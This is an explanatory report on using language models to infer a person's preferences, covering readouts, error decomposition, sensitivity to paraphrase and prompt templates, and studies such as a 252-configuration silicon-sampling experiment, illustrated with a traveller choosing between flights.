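# Inferring human preferences with language models: instability and uncertainty

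## Asking a language model what a person prefers

Preference inference means estimating what a person would choose, or how much they value something, from evidence about them. Economists usually do this by fitting a statistical model to past choices. An analyst can instead describe what they know about a person to a large language model and ask about that person's preferences, without a survey or purchase history. But the answer can change when the analyst rewords the question, reorders the options or moves to a newer version of the model, even though nothing about the person has changed.

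Software that books travel or shops on a user's behalf has to guess what the user wants. Social scientists use language models to generate silicon samples, sets of survey answers that replace those of human respondents. Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics are among the companies that already market synthetic respondents to supplement or replace human ones, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025).

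A person strictly prefers an umbrella to a jacket if the umbrella is at least as desirable to them as the jacket, but the jacket is not at least as desirable as the umbrella. If each option is at least as desirable as the other, the person is indifferent, as someone caught in the rain might be between an umbrella and a raincoat. This definition of preference and the example come from *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025).

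Suppose a traveller, Ana, flies about six times a year, mostly to see family. She carries only hand luggage, pays for her own tickets, and still complains about a connection she once missed. For her next trip she can take a direct flight for $400 or a one-stop flight for $290. Let *w* be the most she would pay to avoid the stop. She prefers the direct flight if *w* is above $110, prefers the one-stop if it is below $110, and is indifferent if it is exactly $110. The missed connection suggests a higher *w* and paying her own way suggests a lower one, so her description doesn't settle which flight she prefers. Real prompts are similar. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) includes a prompt for flights from Chicago to New York for two adults, with a maximum of $400 a ticket and a strong preference for non-stop flights.

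### The measurement chain

It helps to treat asking a model what a person prefers as a measurement, with the model as only one part of the instrument. A prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout, combines evidence about the person with the question and the options. The model produces output, and the analyst chooses a rule, called a readout, to turn that output into data.

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) built a chain of this kind for real survey respondents. One of their profiles describes a woman aged 39 to 54 with an income of 50,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs, who commutes in second class without luggage and pays her own fare. They prompt the model to act as a transport analyst and give three numbers: what she would pay to save an hour of travel, and how much extra she would pay for a train, or for a car, over a proposed high-speed line if time and cost were equal.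 The readout divides the hourly figure by 60 and uses the result as the weight on each minute in a standard choice model. The choice model then predicts which option she would pick at given times and prices, and the researchers can check these predictions against her survey choices.

Evidence of a person's preferences can also come from past choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model sees three flights in each of five rounds, described by departure time, duration, stops and price. After each round, the model learns which flight a simulated user chose.

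Conversation is another source of evidence about preferences, and the usual one in personal recommendation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food but has not mentioned it. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, and reached dietary restrictions with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, digressed into the regional dishes of Maharashtra and reached dietary restrictions with its fifth. Here too, another language model played the user, so the example is more useful for illustrating the task than for measuring performance with people.

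Each step requires a decision. A configuration is one full set of these decisions, covering the model and its version, the template, the settings and the answer format. The settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model selects each word. Cummins also lists how much demographic detail to supply and whether to ask the survey questions one at a time or all together. Two competent analysts asking about Ana would almost certainly choose different configurations.

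### One person, a population, or the model itself

The same chain can serve three purposes, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Predicting Ana's choice means predicting one person's answer, whereas a silicon sample is usually meant to represent a population and succeeds if it gets the proportions right. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, point out that most evaluations of silicon samples check only those proportions. Using a survey on Taiwan's 2024 election, they gave models each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict that respondent's answers to 14 others. The best model got 52% of the individual answers right, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer.

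A model can match a group's overall preferences without predicting individual preferences well, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers would take a direct flight and the rest a cheaper one-stop flight. A model that assigns "direct" to 60 of them at random and "one-stop" to the others reproduces the split exactly, but is right about only about 52 travellers on average. A model that answers "direct" for everybody is right about 60, but predicts that nobody takes the one-stop flight. Average error can also be misleading when the answers are scores on a scale. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that, on personality questionnaires, a model can reach a low average error by staying close to people's typical scores, without capturing much about the individual.

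The third purpose is to study the model's own choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user the prompt did not describe, then inferred the trade-offs behind those choices. Llama 3.3 70B chose as if access to the hotel's club were worth 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night, against 437 in a study of human guests. The higher figure reflects how the model chooses without information about the user, rather than any traveller's preference. When the researchers added three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room each time, the implied value of the club rose more than sixfold for Llama and about tenfold for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

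Work on AI welfare studies models' own choices for their own sake. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the format. Such findings are a reason to suspect that predictions about Ana are also unstable, but they do not show how unstable, because a prompt about Ana contains evidence that constrains the answer.

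### Readouts

Five readouts cover most published work. The entries for Ana are invented, and "A" stands for the direct flight.

| Readout | What the analyst records | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | The option that the model writes | "A" |
| Token probability | The probability that the model assigns to each option's label as its next token (a word or piece of a word) | A 0.82, B 0.18 |
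| Stated number | A quantity that the model writes | "$150 to avoid the stop" |
| Stated distribution | Probabilities that the model writes out for all options | "A 65%, B 35%" |
| Classified open answer | Free text, which a second call sorts into one of the options | "A" |

The choice of readout matters a good deal. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight readout methods on four American and German political surveys, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. It scored individual predictions from 0 to 1, giving each answer option equal weight. On the three surveys about vote choice, forcing the model to write one of the valid options scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than reading the probabilities of the first token. On the fourth, about social change, the two methods did not differ significantly. Asking the model to state a distribution over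 the options did best overall at matching the spread of answers within groups. The better readout therefore depends partly on whether the analyst wants to predict Ana's own answer or the spread of answers among travellers like her.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. One known problem is that a model free to answer in its own words may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", in which case the first token's probabilities give little information about which option follows. Also, a probability of 0.82 on "A" means an 82% chance that Ana prefers the direct flight only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 82% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 82% turn out that way. The models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, including two fine-tuned on the flight task, put more probability on their chosen flight than an ideal reasoner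 with the same evidence would.

Readouts that force a choice also cannot show indifference. If Ana's *w* is exactly $110, she is indifferent, but an answer of "A" records a strict preference. A stated number can at least show indifference by falling exactly on the boundary between the two options.

### Reliability, validity and intervals

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well they reflect what they are meant to measure, in this case the person's preference. Both terms come from psychological testing, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) applies them to language models. If fifty identical calls about Ana all return "A", the direct flight, the measurement is highly reliable under repetition, but it is valid only if she would take that flight.

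A fault in a measurement can even produce high reliability. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines questionnaires that researchers use to measure the personality of models themselves. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or with one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. In humans, this tendency accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. Because the tendency is so steady in models, it produces consistent scores, but the consistency has little to do with personality.

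A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation between samples. Analysts compute a 95% interval with a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Cummins reports a correlation of 0.26 between two attitude scales among 85 people, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. With so few people, the correlation in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to fairly strong.

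The interval applies only to what the analyst sampled, and it is easy to misinterpret with language models. Suppose 100 identical calls about Ana return "A" 70 times. The usual formula gives an interval of about 61% to 79%, which would narrow to about 69% to 71% with 10,000 calls. Both intervals estimate how often this model writes "A" when given this prompt, not the probability that Ana prefers the direct flight.

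To give a probability about Ana herself, the analyst needs a posterior, which is the probability distribution over her possible preferences given the evidence. It might put 65% on values of *w* above $110 and 35% on values below. The analyst computes it by using Bayes' rule to update a prior, the distribution before the evidence. A narrow posterior means that the evidence leaves little uncertainty about her preferences, which a thousand agreeing calls to the model do not establish.

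### Three kinds of error

Suppose the readout is a stated number, the model's estimate of *w* in dollars. Any single answer is then the sum of four terms:

answer = *w* + *s* + *c* + *e*

Here *e* is random variation between replicates, which are repeated calls with an identical prompt and settings. *c* is the deviation specific to one configuration, such as a template that produces higher figures than most. *s* is the shared error, which is the average error about Ana across all the configurations under consideration.

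Suppose Ana's true *w* is $90, so she would take the one-stop flight. The shared error is +$40, this configuration adds $15, and replicates have a standard deviation of $20. An analyst who averages 100 calls will get about $145, with a 95% interval of roughly $141 to $149. Because this narrow interval is entirely above $110, the analyst would choose the wrong flight for Ana.

Repetition shrinks only *e* because *e* is the only term that each call draws afresh. Some draws fall high and others low, and in the average they cancel. The wording, the model and the order of the options stay the same from call to call, so *c* enters every answer with the same sign and size, and so does *s*. If the analyst instead averages over *C* configurations, drawn independently from the set under consideration, with *R* replicates of each, the expected squared error is

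*s*² + (variance of *c*) / *C* + (variance of *e*) / (*C* × *R*)

Raising *R* reduces only the last term, while raising *C* reduces the last two. Neither changes *s*. In Ana's case, averaging over many configurations would bring the estimate down from $145 towards $130, which is still above $110 and still wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between replicates, but results can still vary widely between configurations. Cummins built silicon samples of those 85 people with 252 configurations and looked at the correlation between the same two scales. Among the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, compared with a human correlation of 0.26. Differences between configurations account for most of that range, since little chance variation remains at temperature zero.

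The best measurement of how little repeated sampling helps comes from outside the study of preferences. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the common part made up 90.6% of the error variance. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had no common error. The thirty answers were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. An estimate of Ana's *w* is also a rough numerical guess, but it is not yet known whether the same proportions hold for preferences.

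Their common part mixes *c* and *s* because it belongs to one model at a time. Switching models would separate the two if different models erred independently, but they don't. In the same study, different models' errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed a general tendency to guess towards middling magnitudes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Agreement among three models about Ana is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who know her.

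Shared error about a person has at least two plausible sources. One is stereotyping, which *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists among five distortions in the models it tested. Those models had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, yet their predictions correlated only weakly with the person's later answers. If models trained on similar text all associate paying one's own fare with thrift, they will all bias their estimates of Ana's *w* in the same direction. The other source is evidence missing from the prompt. Ahnert and colleagues list survey respondents whose votes contradicted everything else on record about them, including a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump in 2016. The researchers would not expect a language model to predict that vote from the available attributes, and rewording the prompt would not supply the missing fact.

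Arcanjo and colleagues needed a measure of uncertainty for each traveller's estimated preferences. They tried using the spread of the model's answers across repeated calls, but that spread reflected randomness in text generation, not uncertainty about the traveller. They also asked the model to state a plausible range for each quantity, but had to widen those ranges about sixteenfold before real choices could correct the estimate. In the end they set the width themselves, using the same value for every traveller and dataset.

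## Rewording the question

The wording of a question is one source of *c*, the deviation specific to one configuration. An analyst can ask which flight Ana would choose, pick or book. These three questions have the same true answer, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong.

### What makes two wordings equivalent

Two wordings of a question about Ana are equivalent if they have the same true answer whatever her preferences *w* are. "Which flight would Ana choose?" and "Which flight would Ana pick?" are equivalent. "Which flight would Ana enjoy more?" is not equivalent to them, because she might enjoy the direct flight more and still choose the cheaper one. "Which flight should Ana choose?" is not equivalent to them either, because it asks for advice.

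It is easy to change a question's meaning by accident when paraphrasing it. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) uses 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which could include rent and food as well as tuition. Someone could also think free tuition is fair but oppose it because of the cost. A model that answers yes to one version and no to the other may therefore be responding to a real difference in meaning.

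Language models write most of the paraphrases in this research. Alhetelah and Ahmad used GPT-4o-mini to write both the questions and the paraphrases. One of the two researchers then checked them and adjusted about 7%. With only one checker, they could not measure how often two readers would agree that the meaning had stayed the same. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to reword questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They also checked the reworded questions by hand, but acknowledge that the meaning may still have changed and suggest using several raters.

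A stricter check would apply the definition above by asking the raters whether anyone could truthfully answer the two questions differently. The analyst should discard the pairs that fail before looking at the model's answers, since it is tempting to find fault with a paraphrase once it has produced an awkward result.

### Scoring a change of answer

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of paraphrases that produce a different answer from the original wording. If the original returns "direct" for Ana, and five paraphrases return "direct" four times and "one-stop" once, the flip rate is 20%. Alhetelah and Ahmad use a close relative, the consistency rate, which compares each answer with the most common one in the group:

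consistency rate = paraphrases giving the most common answer / all paraphrases

For Ana, this is 80%. The consistency rate can make a model look more stable than it is because the rate never gets near zero. With two options and five paraphrases, the minimum is 60%, and a model that chose at random each time would average 69%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

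Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between answers to the original and answers to the paraphrases. *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each option kept its frequency in each set. Suppose a model answers "direct" for 95% of travellers under both wordings, and its two answers match for 93% of travellers. Unrelated answers would match for 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.26.

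When the readout is a stated number, the analyst can compare the mean answer under each wording. If a rewording lowers the model's average estimate of Ana's *w* from $150 to $130, the estimate stays above the $110 boundary and the predicted choice is still the direct flight. A smaller drop, from $115 to $105, crosses the boundary and reverses the predicted choice. Flip rates therefore depend on how close the estimates are to the boundary as well as on how far the wording moves them.

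Calling the model repeatedly with each wording gives a distribution of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two of these distributions, *P* and *Q*, by summing *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) over the possible answers. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, so it is the same whichever distribution comes first and stays finite when an answer never occurs under one wording. Both can detect changes that don't affect the mean, such as a shift from moderate answers to an even split between extremes.

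Any of these scores can be misleading if the model's answers vary between identical calls. If a model writes "direct" in 70% of calls, for example, two batches of 25 calls with the same wording will contain equal counts of "direct" only about 12% of the time. To allow for this, the analyst can run the original wording twice and compare the difference between wordings with the difference between those two runs.

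### How far paraphrases move answers

Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models 62 questions in their original form and with changes such as paraphrases, synonyms, typos and reversed options. They asked each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The prompts did not describe a respondent, so the study measures the models' own answers rather than predictions about people.

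A question counted as fully stable only if paraphrasing it left the distribution of answers exactly the same. This was true of 66% of questions for Llama 3.3 70B and 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 16% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2% for Llama 3.2 1B.

The lowest figures exaggerate the effect of wording. Llama 3.2 1B varied so much between identical calls that it would often have failed this test without a paraphrase. Wording is a more likely explanation for the changes in Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. Both gave the same answer every time when the researchers repeated a question with a ten-point scale, but after paraphrasing, their answers stayed the same on only 53% and 29% of questions, respectively. Some of Yi's changes may be in whether it gave a valid answer, since its share of refusals and invalid answers rose from 6.5% to 35.5% after paraphrasing.

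For most of the models, replacing five words with synonyms changed fewer answers than paraphrasing the whole question. Yi kept the same answer to 65% of questions after the synonym replacement, more than twice as many as after the paraphrasing.

Alhetelah and Ahmad's results look much better. They set the temperature to zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash had consistency rates of about 91%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had somewhat lower rates and much lower kappas, 0.31 each compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three. These two models also agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts. If both gave the same answer to nearly every prompt, that would explain their low kappas and their agreement with each other.

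Claude had the highest kappa but agreed with each of the other models on only 33% to 48% of prompts. If the models had been predicting one person's answers instead of giving their own opinions, then on most questions either Claude or the other model would have been wrong, however stable both were.

Much of the gap between these studies probably comes from the scoring. An exact match between two sets of 25 answers, sometimes on a ten-point scale, is harder to get than agreement among five one-word answers. *The Generation Gap* (2024) shows how much the choice of score matters within one dataset. It asked 249 World Values Survey questions with eight prompts each. At least one prompt produced a different answer from the rest on 56.3% of the questions, but at least six of the eight prompts agreed on 68.1%.

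None of the models in these studies is current, and none had to predict a particular person's answers. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that describing the respondent might make answers more robust, which is plausible because the description gives the model something to base an answer on.

### Stable answers that ignore the meaning

A low flip rate does not show that a model has understood the question, because a model that always answered "direct" would have a flip rate of zero. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of failure in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using small wording changes that alter the meaning.

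The researchers started with 30 short moral scenarios from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. They rewrote each scenario while keeping most of the words, sometimes changing only a single letter, and collected ratings of both versions from people and models. The table shows average ratings for four scenarios, with negative numbers for acts that the raters considered wrong.

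| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

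GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same ratings to both versions of the beard, lift and debt scenarios, while people changed theirs by about three points. But its rating of copying moved further than people's did.

Dataconomy's *Study finds LLMs cannot reliably simulate human psychology* (2025) reports that people's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios had an overall correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.80 for Llama 3.1, 0.83 for Centaur, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The average rating moved by 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4.

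Schröder and colleagues argue that training prepares a model for text that looks similar to what it has seen, rather than text with a similar meaning. They also think the original scenarios resemble text that is common in training data. Some of the results have a more charitable explanation. "Elderly mosquito" looks like a mistake, and a model that read it as "elderly neighbour" would sensibly give the original rating. This doesn't explain the debt scenario, where the reworded sentence is ordinary. A second study of Centaur, covered by Neuroscience News, also suggests that the model fails to respond to the intent of the language it receives.

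People disagreed a lot, which the human averages don't show. Their ratings of shaving the elder had a standard deviation of 2.26, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini. The model was most consistent where the average human rating would be a poor predictor of what any one person thought.

An analyst can run a similar check on answers about Ana without knowing her preferences. If the price of the direct flight drops from $400 to $300 and nothing else changes, she cannot become less likely to take it, and under most descriptions of her she would become much more likely to. If her employer starts paying for her tickets, the estimate of the extra cost she would accept should rise. A configuration that gives the same answer to these altered questions as to the original is not using the price or the information about her, and passing a paraphrase test would not make up for that.

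### People are swayed by wording too

Survey respondents are also sensitive to wording. For example, many tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A model whose answers change with the wording may just be behaving like the people it learned from.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to shift people's answers, and others in ways that don't affect people, such as typing errors. A model that resembles people should shift its answers in the same direction as they do on the first kind of pair and give the same answer to both questions on the second. The models generally failed, particularly those trained on human feedback. Even models that shifted in the same direction as people also reacted to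 changes that people ignore. The models are now very old, but the test is still good because it can distinguish resemblance to people from general instability.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same variations in instructions. Both groups rated how offensive a text was and classified the emotion in a text, so the tasks measured judgements of text rather than preferences. Ten people rated each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Each model answered 100 times.

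The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original instructions was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Any two groups of ten people will give different ratings even if their instructions are identical, so the higher average doesn't necessarily mean that people are more easily swayed. The spread of the divergences is more informative. For people, the divergence was about the same whichever change the researchers made, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is what sampling noise would produce. For models, the standard deviation was 0.14, because some changes had a large effect and others almost none.

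Statistical tests on the pooled human ratings found significant effects for eight of 18 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. Both people and models changed their ratings when the researchers replaced the set of labels. Reversing the labels also significantly shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling them shifted people's emotion ratings, though Li and colleagues emphasise that such changes affect people less than models. A minor change to a conjunction, the closest thing to a pure paraphrase in the human study, had no detectable effect on people and very little on models.

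People are sensitive to wording, but models often react to different changes or by different amounts, so human sensitivity does not justify theirs. The human results also compare groups of people, so they do not measure how much one person's answer would change.

### When a wording effect is an error

Whether a wording effect is an error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the aim is to predict which flight Ana will book, the wording of the prompt should not change the prediction, because she never sees it. Any effect it has is an error, even if the wording would also affect people answering the same question. The analyst can reduce this error by averaging over several paraphrases, and can treat wording as one component of the total variation.

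To predict how Ana will answer a particular survey question, the analyst should give the model the survey's exact wording, because Ana will see that wording and the model has to predict its effect on her. Similarly, a company that uses a silicon sample to compare two drafts of a questionnaire needs the sample's answers to shift between drafts as much as real respondents' would. Averaging over paraphrases would remove the effect the company wants to measure. Li and colleagues' results support using the same wording, because the distribution of a model's ratings was generally closer to that of people's ratings when both had the same instructions.

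Sometimes the wording is part of the choice. Suppose the airline's website advertises the one-stop flight as a chance to explore Lisbon, which appeals to Ana. The advertisement then belongs word for word in the prompt's description of that flight, and the analyst can vary the rest of the question. If Ana would choose differently without the advertisement, no single value of *w* describes her, and the estimate applies only to the flight as the airline presents it.

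To claim that a model reproduces a human wording effect, researchers need human answers under both wordings. A match in the direction of the shift is weak evidence, since a model whose answers shifted at random would match about half the time. The size of the shift should match too, and the model's answers should not shift under wording changes that don't affect people's answers.

### Paraphrases and the surrounding task

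Paraphrase tests change a question's wording but not its purpose, and changing the purpose can have a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

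On Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing significantly changed the choices in three of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the task did so in 22 of 60 (37%). At the researchers' 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 comparisons and three in 60, so the effect of paraphrasing was barely distinguishable from chance. The test may understate this effect because it included only choices that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two countries. These were about 80% of the total, and the rest probably included many of the close choices that a paraphrase could change.

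These are the models' own preferences, and no prompt described a person whose choice the model had to predict. Some of the shift could also be reasonable, because changing the task changes more than the wording of the question. The best country for a video may not be the best one for a school essay.

That defence does not apply to Ana, because her preference is the same whether the model's answer goes into a booking tool or a market research report. A difference between the two answers would therefore be an error, and it could be large in money terms. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues estimated the rate at which models trade money against human lives, and the highest rate across the five tasks was typically 1.89 times the lowest. Ana's *w* is also a rate of exchange, between money and a stop, but nobody has shown whether estimates of it would vary as much. An analyst who tests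 only paraphrases would miss any such variation, because the stated task is usually part of the template and stays the same in every version.

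## Prompt templates, settings and types of question

Besides stating the task, a template fixes which facts about Ana the model receives, whether it answers questions about her separately or together, and what form an answer can take. Outside the template, the analyst sets the temperature or, for models that write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning effort. Each choice contributes to *c*, and few have an obviously correct value.

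### Which facts about the person appear

*ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a website where researchers can survey "digital twins", simulated versions of real survey respondents. The researchers choose whether the model sees a respondent's full record of 500 questions and answers, a paragraph summarising that record, or demographic details alone. An analyst could describe Ana at the same three levels of detail. Differences between the resulting estimates of *w* would not necessarily be errors, because the three descriptions contain different evidence.

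Models often change their answer when given a fact that has no bearing on the question. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described a user to a model, reversed one attribute, and measured the change in a choice that the attribute should not affect. In one example, the attribute is the user's liking for risk and the choice is between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. With two options, their measure is the change in the probability of either one. If a model gives tangerine a probability of 0.70 for a risk-seeking user and 0.40 for a cautious one, the change is 0.30, which counts as a shift because it is above their threshold of 0.15.

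When the description doesn't mention colour, a shift could be reasonable, since people who like risk may also like bright colours. Ren and colleagues therefore added a statement about the unrelated preference. When the statement gave a definite preference, such as for muted colours, five open-weight models shifted on at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When the statement said that the user had no consistent preference, they still shifted on 37.7% to 76.3%.

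These shifts don't harm a user who is indifferent between phone cases, but they can also affect choices that matter. In simulated investment decisions, adding colour labels to the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of the user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points, even though the description said the user had no colour preference. An analyst can check for this problem by adding an irrelevant fact to Ana's description, such as the colour of her bag, and seeing whether the estimate of *w* changes by more than it does between identical calls.

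To choose which attributes to include, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using survey data on people's answers to the same question, or a similar one, to identify the most important ones. When the aim is to simulate a group, more detail also has a drawback because, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, finer categories leave fewer human respondents to compare with the simulated ones.

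Another approach is to vary the format of the description. For each simulated respondent, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly draws one of three instructions and one of three persona wordings, and shuffles the order of the attributes. This suits a silicon sample, because deviations specific to one format partly cancel out across respondents. It helps less with a single person, because each respondent keeps the same format for all 100 questions. If Ana were one of the respondents, the same deviation could affect every answer about her.

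### Together or one at a time

*QSTN* (2025), which presents software for running questionnaires on language models, distinguishes three ways to ask several questions. The analyst can start a new conversation for each question, ask the questions in turn within one conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. Only separate conversations prevent one answer from influencing another.

Cost is a reason to ask several questions in one prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, estimate that predicting every answer in the World Values Survey separately would take 25 million prompts and cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra or $58,552 with Claude Fable 5. Their method groups related questions in one prompt, along with the respondent's known answers to other questions. Across four surveys and four models, it used less than half as many tokens, ran 3.3 to 14 times faster and generally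 predicted individual answers more accurately.

The improvement in accuracy may not be due to asking the questions together, because the method also lets each question draw on known answers selected for the others and puts the questions it rates as easiest first. Still, a model's earlier answers could plausibly help. If it correctly predicts how important religion is to someone, that prediction is evidence about their view of same-sex marriage, but an incorrect prediction would mislead the model.

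Asking questions together also makes consistency harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst asks for Ana's *w* and then, in the same conversation, which flight she would choose. If the model writes "$150" and then "direct", it may have based the second answer on the first. To test whether two questions give the same result, the analyst has to ask them in separate conversations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses this idea to audit simulated survey respondents, comparing one call that contains all 68 questions with 12 calls that each cover one subscale.

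### Temperature and reasoning effort

When an answer is one token long, a temperature of *t* raises each option's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so they sum to one. In the earlier table of readouts, the model gave the direct flight a probability of 0.82 and the one-stop flight 0.18. If those are the probabilities at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.95 and 0.05, and a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers "direct".

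The direct flight is the most probable answer at every temperature, but the share of calls that return it varies from 73% to 100%. This is another reason not to treat that share as the probability that Ana prefers the direct flight. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that, when the options are fixed, temperature has little effect on the content of individual answers but a meaningful effect on their distribution across repeated calls. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a different word early on can lead to a different answer, so even the most common answer may change.

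Some results are fairly robust to temperature. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate distributions of preferences for flights, restaurants and products. The models disagreed substantially even about the most probable outcomes, and still did when the researchers changed the temperature, the prompt or the ordering. Reusens and colleagues repeated their hotel experiment, which measured the models' own choices, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The implied values varied more between runs for some models than for others, and varied least for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

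The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at each of its reasoning-effort settings and detected no effect on the model's own choices between two options. But with 40 answers per item, a 95% interval around an even split extends about 15 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) found that prompting for explicit reasoning narrowed the distribution of simulated survey answers and made it less like the human one. It suggests that written reasoning commits the model to a single justification. *SocioBench* (2025) found that requiring a reason had only a minor effect. In the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues, asking for reasoning before the answer lowered the score for individual predictions by 0.01 to 0.02 on the three surveys about vote choice, and raised it by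 about 0.04 on the survey about social change. So reasoning may barely change a prediction about Ana but still distort the spread of answers among travellers like her.

### 252 silicon samples of the same people

Studies that change one setting at a time cannot show how much two reasonable analysts' results might differ. Cummins varied four choices together. The 85 people in his first study had answered six questions about whether people get what they deserve and rated their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

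He used nine models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort and five at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations. He ran each combination with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions, making 252 configurations. He used each configuration to predict the answers of all 85 people.

None of them ranked people well. The correlation between real and simulated scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world, and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings. Giving the model extensive demographic details generally helped, but the correlations stayed low.

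The correlation between the two scales varied much more across configurations. It was 0.26 in the human data but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 232 configurations with usable results. The range was the same at temperature zero alone. An analyst could therefore have concluded that the relationship was strongly positive, absent or negative. The average was 0.21, close to the human figure.

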